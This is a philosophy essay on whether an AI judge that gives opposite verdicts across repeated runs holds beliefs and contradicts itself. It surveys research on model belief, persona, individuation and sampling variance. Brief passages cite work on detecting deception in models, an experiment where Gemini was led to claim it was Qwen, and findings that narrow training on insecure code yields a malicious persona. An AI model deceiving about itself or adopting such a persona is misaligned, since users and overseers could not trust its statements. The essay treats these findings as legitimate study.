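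Coherence requires full beliefs to be logically consistent, or nearly so, and degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms. It also requires that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning leave the belief unchanged, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value. Finally, it requires the representation to be rich, which means that if it covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it also covers the two joined by "and".

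Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence: standard theories of belief include it, a measurement that changes with trivial rewording is a poor one, and coherence lets us understand the model as seeing the world in roughly one way. If a model seemed sure that seven is larger than two and equally sure that two is not smaller than seven, we would not know what it believed about the two numbers.

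Nobody is perfectly coherent. People misjudge probabilities in well-documented ways, but they are coherent enough that we can still explain what they do by their beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the same of language models. Other things being equal, the more coherent a representation is, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like.

Many coherent things are not beliefs, so coherence alone is not enough. A complete and consistent description of an imaginary world would obey every law of logic without being anyone's opinion about the real one. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention the property of being believed by most Westerners, which a model might track without sharing the beliefs. A narrow test of coherence is even easier to pass. A program could mark every sentence containing "not" as false and every other sentence as true. It would never mark both "The refund period is 30 days"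 and "The refund period is not 30 days" as true, though it has no information about refunds. A broader test would reveal the inconsistency, because the program would also mark "The refund period is 14 days" as true.

Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities can read the model's beliefs about numbers. Some evidence suggests that models don't meet this requirement. In one study, the internal pattern that separated true from false sentences about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences.

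The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

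All four requirements concern what a model believes at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs at different times should fit together, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. The manager's ten verdicts came from ten conversations, so they do not by themselves show that any representation inside the judge is incoherent.

### A dilemma about contradictory believers

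If beliefs require consistency, a system can hold some contradictory beliefs only if most of its beliefs fit together. A system too inconsistent to meet this condition has no beliefs, so it would be wrong to accuse it of holding contradictory ones.

One might object that this makes contradictory believers impossible by definition. If a politician contradicts himself on taxes, defence and schools, it would be odd to say that he would stop having contradictory beliefs if he contradicted himself much more.

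The reply is that we attribute beliefs together and by degrees. We understand what the politician thinks about taxes partly through what he thinks about money, voters and government, and most of those beliefs are too dull to mention. As his contradictions spread, our account of his opinions gets vaguer and predicts less. We gradually become less able to say what he believes, and so have weaker grounds for saying that one of his beliefs conflicts with another, but at no point does he become consistent.

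I would be too quick to conclude that widespread contradiction always has this effect.

In *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, O'Brien (2006) describes an imaginary community whose members are under moral pressure to believe whatever anyone tells them, and so end up with contradictory beliefs on many subjects. O'Brien argues that we can still understand them because we know their situation and moral code, and that Davidson was therefore wrong to demand logical consistency.

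The example shows that contradictions can be common if something else makes them predictable. A language model that agrees with whatever a user suggests is a little like a member of this community. But even these people need a good deal of order in their thinking, because they have to understand what others tell them and treat "The well is dry" and "The well is not dry" as different messages. A thirsty villager who has heard both must either take a bucket to the well or stay at home, and his choice will suggest that one belief influences him more than the other.

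Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational, but he argued in 1982 that we can make sense of this only by supposing that the mind has divisions. A shopkeeper might believe that his business is sound when he talks to his wife and believe that it is failing when he moves his savings, with each belief belonging to a separate, internally consistent part of his mind. John Heil objected that this is implausible and that irrationality has other explanations. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against him. If the idea is applied to the manager's judge, the parts are separate conversations, and it is disputable whether they still make up one believer.

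The dilemma is a weak defense of the judge, because the judge is accused of contradicting itself about only one reply. Suppose it returns "acceptable" almost every time for good replies and "unacceptable" almost every time for bad ones, and splits 0.7 to 0.3 on this reply alone. Its other verdicts are good evidence that it uses the two words with their ordinary meanings, so we can make sense of a conflict over one reply. If a judge instead split 0.7 to 0.3 on every reply, polite or abusive, its verdicts would carry no information about the replies, and an interpreter would have no more reason to attribute beliefs to it than to a weighted coin.

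### Arational and irrational models

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. Something is arational if the norms of rationality do not apply to it, as with a toaster. Something is irrational if the norms apply to it and it breaks them, as a person with contradictory beliefs does. They argue that a language model can be either arational or irrational, depending on how its developers trained it.

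Their argument rests on the premise that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you are not, but believing it would be a defect because the belief is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen.

Hofweber and colleagues call a model that has only learned to predict text "pre-trained", and argue that its internal states are correct if they help it predict text. Those states might include a true and detailed representation of the world, but a simpler, false one would do its job better if it predicted the text better. Truth is not the standard for these states, so they are not beliefs. The norm against contradictory beliefs therefore does not apply, and a pre-trained model that supports both p and not-p is arational.

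Further training can change this. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings, its internal states gain the additional function of being true and can then be beliefs. Two inconsistent beliefs cannot both be true, so having both conflicts with the function of beliefs and makes the model irrational. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera could have a similar effect by making a model's states respond to its surroundings. They think training text could too, if developers chose it because it was true, but not if it just happened to be true.

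A model's training may not determine the standard of correctness for its states. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but humans track the truth, at least in some domains. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, because they allow that a pre-trained model might represent the world accurately. But the comparison with evolution creates a difficulty for them. If the standard for a state is whatever the process that shaped it rewarded, human opinions would be correct when they helped people reproduce, and humans would have no beliefs either. One could answer that evolution favoured accurate perception and memory because accuracy helped people survive, so truth became part of their function. But accuracy often helps a model predict text too, so the same argument might imply that a pre-trained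 model has beliefs.

The effect of further training is also not entirely clear. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that people who rate answers can reward only what they believe is true. Herrmann and Levinstein say such training produces models that are better at telling users what they want to hear.

Training a model both to predict text and to be truthful can create conflicting demands. Suppose its training text contains many claims that kind lies to customers are acceptable and many that they are not. Predicting the text well means reproducing both opinions, while being truthful rules out at least one. If the model then endorses both, it may be irrational, or it may have learned its text well. According to Hofweber and colleagues, humans do not face quite this conflict because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

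Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model only on consistent text, since any inconsistency would then come from the model. But current models are trained on text known to be inconsistent, and nobody has a practical way to check that much text. Even for simple logical formulas, no known method can test every large collection for consistency in a reasonable time. Smaller experiments on partly artificial text, like the one Hofweber and colleagues describe, are more realistic.

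The manager's judge has had further training, as commercial chatbots generally have, so on this account it could be irrational. But the norm applies to the judge's internal states, and a consistent state might produce opposite verdicts.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could account for many different answers from the same model. They worked in the tradition of Davidson and Lewis, in which a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, but did not claim to settle whether that view is right.

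They gave the model three kinds of yes-or-no question, with 500 cases of each. The first was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, given the patient's profile. The second was whether a particular player was a werewolf in a game of Werewolf, where players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, given a transcript of the game. The third was whether the average result of a social science experiment would be higher in one condition than in the other, given a description of the experiment.

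For every case, they gave the model 16 prompts at temperature 1. In one, the model had to give a probability between 0 and 1, and in two it had to choose from five ranges or descriptions of likelihood. In the other 13 it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, in one prompt the instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. In another, missing a case was described as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the model was offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than one third. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore give the same answer to all three.

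Smolin and Wilder then assumed that behind the 16 answers lay one number, z, the model's degree of belief. They took its stated probability to vary around z. For each decision they used the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

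The formula is simple because, with a flexible enough rule, one number could encode any pattern of answers. The test would then rule nothing out, as the critic of Lewis feared. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a version with two hidden numbers, but neither predicted noticeably better.

Smolin and Wilder found that, for highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and across the nine models predictability broadly rose with general capability. For the most capable models, the method also worked well on types of decision, and on whole subjects, that had not been used in the estimates.

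The wording of a decision also affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. The strongest models showed little of this effect and came closest to the thresholds specified in the prompts. For the best models, the single stated probability also had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This partly answers the worry that a stated probability is only another sample, since in these models we can learn a lot about the other answers from that sample.

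The results have limits. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 answers were in a usable form, and so discarded 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for one model, Llama 3.1 70B. They studied single decisions about matters of fact, so a model that is predictable about kidney disease might still be erratic about what is acceptable. The scores also compare different cases with each other, so a model could rank clear cases perfectly and still give opposite answers when asked repeatedly about a borderline one.

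Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could also accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything. A clerk who knew no medicine would pass the test by looking up each patient on a printed risk chart and using that figure to answer all 16 prompts. Interpreters in Davidson's tradition could reply that the clerk and the chart together hold something like an opinion about the patient. Hofweber and colleagues would want to know whether truth was the standard for the states behind the answers, which no predictability score can establish.

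### How a stable belief produces opposite verdicts

The formula shows how a model could give opposite verdicts without changing its mind. Suppose the question is whether the customer reply states the refund period correctly, and the judge tends to return "correct" when its degree of belief is above 0.6. The number β determines how strictly it keeps to that threshold. These are the resulting probabilities of "correct":

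| Degree of belief | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Over 0.99 |

A split of about 0.7 to 0.3 appears twice in the table. It can come from a judge whose degree of belief is 0.70 and who applies its threshold loosely, or from one whose degree of belief is 0.62 and who applies it quite strictly. The Minimal Assent Connection would assign both a credence of about 0.7. Repeating the question cannot distinguish the two judges, but asking different questions about the same reply might.

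Human examiners are familiar with the second case. A teacher may give an essay 51 marks when the pass mark is 50. If she marks it again a month later, she may give it 49. The student now fails, though the teacher's opinion of the essay has barely changed. The two results don't show that she first believed the essay was good and later believed it was bad.

If the judge is like this teacher, its belief is consistent and only its verdicts conflict. But the formula cannot show that the belief is stable, because it treats any variation the answers do not share as noise. To find out whether the belief changes between runs, one has to look at what happens while the model reasons.

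### Branching a model after partial reasoning

Smolin and Wilder did this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They asked each model to reason about how likely something was, without asking for a number, and sampled five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each subject. They then went back to the end of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability five separate times, which gave 25 answers per case from each model.

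Answers from the same branch were more alike than answers from different branches. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to one case came from differences between branches. For example, suppose that half the branches lead to an average answer of 0.8 and half to an average of 0.4, and that answers within a branch usually fall about 0.2 above or below its average. Half of the variation then comes from the reasoning and half from the final answer.

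In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder put all 16 prompts to the model after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same piece. They conclude that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons.

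The comparison with the teacher is therefore only partly right for a judge that reasons before its verdict. Some opposite verdicts may be noise around one belief, while others may come from runs in which the reasoning led to different beliefs. How much each contributes probably varies between models, and the two models that Smolin and Wilder branched were not among the strongest they tested.

### Which of two conflicting statements shows the belief

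When a person says two incompatible things, we often look at what he does to tell which he believes. If a man tells his guests that the ice is safe and his children that it is not, he shows his opinion by walking around the lake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that this method often fails with language models. The paper is about detecting deception in models, which requires knowing what they believe. Contradictory statements are easy to catch, but a model that only converses does nothing except make statements, so it is unclear which of the two reflects its belief.

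They explain the difficulty by the way beliefs, desires and actions fit together. If we know two, we can often work out the third. We know that dogs want food, so if a dog goes to an unguarded plate of food, we can infer that it probably believes it can eat the food. We are unsure what language models want, if they want anything, so even a clear action may fit several beliefs.

A model's beliefs may also change with the text it is given. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they gave Gemini a more theatrical role, such as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, a request to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Smith and colleagues suggest that the first instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini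 may be sincere both when it says "I am Qwen" in one conversation and when it says "I am Gemini" in another.

Smith and colleagues suggest that models that act, for instance by writing and running software, may provide better evidence. The firm could let its judge send approved replies to customers and hold back the rest. This would help if the judge called a reply unacceptable and then sent it. But its decision to send a reply would also be a sample, so it might send the same reply in seven runs and hold it back in three. The manager would then have conflicting actions to interpret as well as conflicting words.

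In the simplest version of the example, where the judge answers with one word, the ten runs differed only in the random draw, so whatever the judge believed about the reply before the draw, it believed in all ten. This argument is a better guide to the judge's beliefs than the majority verdict, which was "acceptable" in seven of the ten runs. The opposite verdicts therefore cannot show that some runs believed the reply was acceptable while others believed it was not. Either some of the verdicts misreport a full belief, or all ten are crude reports of the same uncertain state.

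The argument does not apply to a judge that writes out its reasoning first. Each run reaches its verdict with different text in its context, and the branching experiment suggests that this text can change what the model is disposed to say about the case. The seven runs and the three may then each sincerely report what their own reasoning led them to believe.

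## Whether two samples have the same speaker

When two inspectors disagree, neither has contradicted himself. To accuse the judge of self-contradiction, the manager therefore has to show that the seven "acceptable" verdicts and the three "unacceptable" ones came from the same speaker. Philosophers disagree about what that speaker could be.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem, the problem of determining which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that it arises even for someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction, because that person must still specify who holds the beliefs in the fiction.

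The manager's case has four main candidates for the speaker. The first is the weights, which are the same in all ten runs. The second is the conversation instance, which is a single run. The third is the character, a personality that the model displays, such as a helpful assistant, and that may recur in many runs. The fourth is the product, which is the judge as the firm installed it, together with the company responsible for it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a different list of six that includes a collective of instances and a lineage of models.

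The hardware is a poor candidate for the speaker. A service may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas. One chip also handles many users' conversations at once, so two samples from the same chip need not have the same speaker.

### The case against the weights

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", which behave as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they really do. He identifies a quasi-agent with a virtual entity that depends on the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons he gives for denying that users talk to the model itself. A model is an abstract object, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, while the thing the user talks to seems to change. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single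 set of opinions fits it.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism, the approach to belief that Davidson and Lewis took. They think attributing beliefs and desires to a whole model does not predict its behaviour well enough. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman instead look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

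If incoherence were always a reason to divide a speaker in two, nobody could contradict himself. A salesman who told two clients opposite things about a contract would count as two salesmen, each consistent. So we need a reason other than the conflict itself to say that two verdicts have different speakers.

The argument from varied behaviour is also weaker for the manager's judge than for chatbots in general. A model that plays a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next has no single set of opinions, but the judge has one job and received the same request ten times. If its verdicts on other customer replies are steady, we might predict all its verdicts quite well by imagining one inspector who finds this reply borderline. This would give interpretationists some reason to treat the runs as one subject for this job. The reason would be weaker if the judge reasoned before each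 verdict, because Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests that different reasoning can lead to different beliefs.

### What holds one conversation together

Beckmann and Butlin base their case for the conversation instance, which they call the virtual instance, on how a model reuses its earlier computations. For each token, the model stores keys, which work like index entries, and values, which hold the information itself. At every later token, it compares a query with the stored keys to retrieve the most relevant values. Beckmann and Butlin call these links between tokens attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of them, with 8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens.

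Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern representing "rabbit" became active before the model began writing the line. The attention streams carried that pattern forward, and the line ended in "rabbit". Nothing like this passes between the manager's ten separate runs.

Beckmann and Butlin also altered the stored values in a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as a conscious being. They shifted the values for the model's own earlier words towards its usual assistant personality, but left the text of the conversation unchanged. Before the shift, the model answered "Who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all ten times. They call the result preliminary, but it suggests that a model's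 later turns depend on internal traces of its earlier turns as well as on the transcript.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even one conversation has a lasting speaker. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment. Giving every doctor a full transcript of the earlier appointments would not make them the same doctor. The post replies that the doctors have different brains and have had different mornings, whereas the steps of a conversation share weights and text.

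The post also considers whether random sampling breaks the connection. In its example, someone lists five activities with probabilities, lets a random sampler choose one, and does it. If the sampler picks a walk, which had a probability of only 10 per cent, the person who goes for the walk is still the person who wrote the list. This is a good answer to the idea that every random draw creates a new speaker. But the person does only one of the activities, so the example doesn't show that two draws from one list belong to the same speaker.

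Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about conversations in which the service switches models partway through. The new model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it has to process the whole transcript again and form its own. If it took over the rhyme after "His hunger", it might write "grew into a lifelong habit" instead of ending the line with "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a second mind has replaced the first. Chalmers favours treating the thread as the subject, where a thread is a series of instances that take over the conversation from one another. So if the old model, acting as the judge, said "acceptable" and the new one said "unacceptable", Chalmers could find one subject contradicting itself, while Beckmann and Butlin would find two minds disagreeing.

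### One character in many runs

Beckmann and Butlin think characters deserve more attention. They define a persona as a stable and recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. They cite a study in which researchers had three models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, just four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between the roles, though in the other two it took 8 and 19. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly malicious personality. Beckmann and Butlin take such results as evidence that some personas are organised structures inside the model and not just passing performances.

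They use this evidence to develop two views. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that changes persona halfway contains two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears, so the same helpful assistant would be present in all ten of the manager's runs.

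Chanda, an engineer in the television series *Pantheon*, illustrates the model-persona view. His captors upload his mind, run copies of it in parallel and wipe the copies' memories every day. No copy knows about the others, but they all share his skills and values, and it seems natural to call each of them Chanda.

Beckmann and Butlin notice that the model-persona view allows one mind to believe both p and not-p. If two users tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, it may believe each user in that user's conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think this is less serious than it looks, because people also hold different beliefs at different times, and in both cases different experiences explain the difference.

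That defence doesn't work for the manager's judge. All ten runs received the same request, so different inputs can't explain the opposite verdicts. If the judge reasons before giving a verdict, each run does have different text in its context by then, but the run generated that text itself, and the text differs only because of random sampling. If the same persona is speaking in all ten runs, it has given incompatible answers on the same information.

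Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between their two new views and the plain conversation instance. The model-persona view depends most on the claim that personas have natural boundaries, and there is still little evidence for that claim. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch that a character may have a mind even if several models help to produce it. On their account the character emerges within a conversation, so the manager has little reason to combine ten separate runs.

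### The guessing game

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. The chatbot plays a part that fits the text so far, and many parts may fit equally well. They explain this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions.

In twenty questions, a person who plays fairly chooses the object at the start. A chatbot usually doesn't, and instead produces each answer to fit the ones before. Suppose it has agreed that the object belongs in a kitchen, is made of metal and fits in a drawer. The user gives up, and the chatbot answers that the object was a whisk. The user regenerates that reply, and this time the answer is a fork, which also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if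 the chatbot had chosen an object at the start.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a version of the game for students and compares it to one that the physicist John Wheeler described. In Wheeler's version, the people answering don't agree on an object in advance. They only have to keep their answers consistent, so an object emerges from the questions.

If regenerating the judge's last word changes "acceptable" to "unacceptable", the judge had not settled on a verdict before the draw. The first verdict therefore did not report an earlier decision, and the second does not show a change of mind. The two verdicts still conflict because they are about the reply, and whether the reply states the refund period correctly does not depend on what the judge had settled. This differs from "I was thinking of a whisk", which is about the player and is false if the player had chosen nothing. The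 judge may still have had some other fixed state, such as a credence of 0.7, that could produce both verdicts.

Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot could easily commit to its object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Judges that reason before giving a verdict can do something similar. If a judge has concluded in its reasoning that the customer reply breaks the firm's policy, regenerating only the last word will usually give the same verdict, but regenerating the reasoning as well may reverse it. In either case, the software deletes the first verdict from the conversation, and the new reply neither defends nor retracts it.

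Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no voice apart from the characters it plays, and that it makes little sense to speak literally of its beliefs. Opposite samples might therefore come from different characters, such as a lenient inspector and a strict one, who both fit the manager's request. But their account mostly concerns models trained only to predict text. Beckmann and Butlin cite later work suggesting that further training makes one assistant character much more likely than the others. When a commercial model is the judge, it is more natural to assume that one inspector gave both verdicts, unless the replies show two personalities.

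### Five ways to get both verdicts

The candidates give different results depending on how the two verdicts arise. The table assumes that each candidate can make assertions or hold beliefs, that nobody has withdrawn either verdict, and that the same character is present throughout.

| Where the verdicts appear | Weights | Conversation instance | Character that recurs across runs | Product and company |
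|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company endorses the reply |
| In two turns of one conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it endorses both turns |
| In two separate conversations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it endorses both verdicts |
| In parallel samples of one prompt | Yes | No | Yes | No, unless it issues both as its verdicts |
| Among ten samples, with only the majority reported | Yes, if unreported samples count | No | Yes, if unreported samples count | No |

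A single reply can contain both verdicts if the judge writes at some length. The judge might begin by calling the customer reply acceptable and end by calling it unacceptable, without retracting the first verdict. Every candidate for the speaker includes that whole reply, so whichever one is the speaker, it has contradicted itself. There is no contradiction if the judge writes "This looks acceptable, but the refund period is wrong, so it is unacceptable", because it is correcting its first verdict.

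In a two-turn conversation, the model produces its second verdict from text that includes the first. So an instance that gives the manager the opposite answer the second time, with no explanation, could have withdrawn its earlier verdict. Some philosophers would still count two speakers if the service had switched models between turns or the conversation had changed the character the model was playing.

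Even if the weights or the recurring character count as the same speaker in two separate conversations, the two verdicts may not contradict each other. One employee might have mentioned that the customer had already complained twice, while the other left this out. The verdicts would then concern different circumstances, and both could be correct. If the conversations contained the same information, the difference between the verdicts can't be explained this way.

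Parallel samples share everything up to the first random draw, but that does not make them one speaker. Suppose a machine makes two exact copies of an inspector while she is still considering a customer reply. One copy passes the reply and the other rejects it. Both remember her childhood, but they are now two people who disagree, and she had given no verdict before the machine copied her. Parallel samples likewise share a past in which no verdict had been given. Nor does a company endorse both samples just by offering them. Some chat services, for example, show two drafts of a reply side by side and ask the user which is better.

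A system that reports the majority of ten samples gives the user one verdict. The user never sees the minority samples, and it is doubtful that anyone has asserted them. The system can still contradict itself if it judges the same reply twice. If each sample independently has a 0.7 chance of being "acceptable" and a 0.3 chance of being "unacceptable", then "acceptable" wins about 85 per cent of the time, "unacceptable" wins about 5 per cent, and the rest are ties. If the system reports ties as undecided, two reports will conflict about 8 per cent of the time. If it counts ties as "unacceptable", this rises to about 26 per cent.

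### Amnesia, spokespeople and committees

A person asked about a conflict between two of his statements can defend one, withdraw the other or explain why they are compatible. None of the manager's runs can do this for another run. If she pastes the third run's verdict into the eighth conversation, the eighth run can discuss it only as an inspector might discuss a colleague's report. Even if it apologises for "my earlier mistake", the verdict remains unchanged in the third conversation.

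However, lack of access alone does not make two speakers. Suppose a man with severe amnesia tells the police in the morning that he locked the office, then forgets the interview and tells them in the afternoon that he did not. He has contradicted himself. The police can show him his signed statement, and if he withdraws it, the withdrawal is permanent. His afternoon self also developed out of his morning self. The manager's seventh and eighth runs both started from the same weights and the same request, as Chanda's copies start each day from the same upload, so the eighth did not develop out of the seventh, and either could have taken place without the other.

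If one spokesperson tells the press that a factory will close and another says that it will stay open, neither has contradicted themselves, but the company has, because it authorised both to speak for it. If two employees gave conflicting opinions of their own in a bar, the company would not have contradicted itself. The judge's runs are like the spokespeople only if the firm has authorised their verdicts. Sharing weights does not give them that authority, just as graduating from the same law school does not authorise two people to speak for the school.

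The best argument for reporting the majority answer across runs is that it gives one verdict even when the runs split seven to three. But the majority answers to related questions can contradict each other even when every run is consistent. Suppose ten runs each answer whether a customer reply is accurate, whether it is polite, and whether it is both. Six call it accurate and six call it polite, but only two runs are in both groups, so only those two say it is both. The majority answers are then that the reply is accurate, that it is polite, and that it is not both.

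### One mind in compartments

Someone who takes the weights to be the speaker could reply that a single mind need not have all its beliefs available at once. In 1982 David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway near it ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs had been in fragments and that different fragments guided him on different occasions, so he never acted on all three beliefs together. The philosopher Andy Egan later argued that such fragmentation can be useful to believers with unreliable sources, because an error in one fragment need not spread to the rest.

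Lewis was one person, and his beliefs were inconsistent before he noticed. So if the weights are a mind with compartments, the judge may contradict itself even though no run has access to another. This account fits best when different situations bring out different answers. For example, a model might call a kind lie acceptable when a request mentions grief and unacceptable when it mentions company policy, as if each topic drew on a different compartment.

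The manager's runs are harder to explain by compartmentalized beliefs, because they differed only in the random draw. If a man tossed a coin to decide which way Nassau Street ran, his answer would not show that his beliefs were in compartments. Lewis could also remove his inconsistency by putting his three beliefs together and correcting them. A run given both verdicts can compare them, but doing so doesn't change the model's weights, so later runs may still produce conflicting verdicts.

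### Holding a named product to one position

An employee who uses the judge sees one product with one name, not weights or conversation instances. If it passes her reply on Monday and rejects the same reply on Tuesday, then whatever philosophers decide about its mind, she may feel entitled to say that it has contradicted itself.

The way speech creates obligations gives her complaint some support. Löhr stresses in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a speaker owes the truth of an assertion to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday owes the truth of that claim to the friend, not to everyone in town. When a chatbot says something false, the user looks for somebody who owes her an apology, but the chatbot seems unable to take responsibility, and its makers neither chose nor foresaw the sentence. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility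 gap.

Many philosophers have tried to close the gap by treating the chatbot as a proxy for its owner. Löhr argues that this fails, because we can make sense of a conversation with a chatbot only if we attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself. We must then either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and Löhr prefers to broaden it.

Broadening responsibility would not settle the employee's case, because she would still have to say which chatbot was responsible. If it is the conversation instance, Monday's run is responsible for defending "acceptable" and Tuesday's for defending "unacceptable", but neither is responsible for explaining the conflict to her. Only something responsible for both conversations could give that explanation, and the firm is the only candidate that clearly can.

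The gap also seems smaller for conflicting verdicts than for a single false one. A standard example in this literature is an office lift that learns from traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer can say it could not have predicted this. The firm cannot predict any particular verdict either, but it can run the judge ten times on a few customer replies and see how often the verdicts split. It also decides whether to use a single sample or the majority verdict. Because it has this much foresight and control, it can hardly blame the judge when two employees receive opposite verdicts on the same reply.

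Someone can be responsible for a conflict without having contradicted themselves. A shop is responsible for its two wall thermometers when they disagree, but it makes inconsistent claims about the temperature only if it vouches for both readings. A firm that presents the judge's output as its decision vouches for that output. A developer vouches for much less when it offers the public a general chatbot with a warning that its answers may be wrong. The shared name gives users a reason to expect one position, but it doesn't prove that the developer has taken one.

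A product can also keep its name when the company replaces the model inside it. If the judge passes a customer reply in March and its successor rejects the same reply in April, no single set of weights or conversation instance has given both verdicts, but the company may have endorsed both. The company can resolve the conflict by withdrawing the March verdicts, which no run could do for the others.

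## What repeated-sampling experiments show about self-contradiction

Researchers can count how often a model returns opposite verdicts, even if philosophers dispute whom to attribute them to. Recent counts range from about one in a thousand to more than three in four, but the studies tested different models and counted different things. A disagreement rate alone does not show whether two samples differ because of the random draw, because somebody changed the wording of the question, or because the model's answers are stable but incompatible.

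Two earlier studies addressed this problem in 2023. Henning Bartsch and colleagues examined whether models treated ambiguous number sequences the same way from one request to the next. Niels Mündler and colleagues had a model write two sentences for the same place in a text and looked for contradictions between them. Mündler's method assumes that the two samples are statements by one speaker, which is in dispute.

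### Asking the identical question again

In the cleanest design, nothing changes between runs. Ayyagari gave four judge models 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from requests people had made to chatbots, and ran every comparison ten times at temperature zero. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.9 per cent of pairs of runs disagreed. Most comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. Among those whose verdict varied, about 40 per cent of pairs disagreed, close to the 42 per cent expected from the manager's judge. Combined with the overall rate of 4.9 per cent, this implies that the verdict varied for roughly one comparison in eight.

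The rate varied greatly between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict in 0.13 per cent of pairs on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari counts a change from "B is better" to "tie" as a disagreement, which is reasonable here because the two verdicts cannot both be true. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the cloud service could have returned some stored answers instead of computing new ones.

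The compared texts stayed fixed, so the variation must have come from the judge or the servers that ran it. The variation was easy to miss in the totals because the main judge put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, even though many individual verdicts changed.

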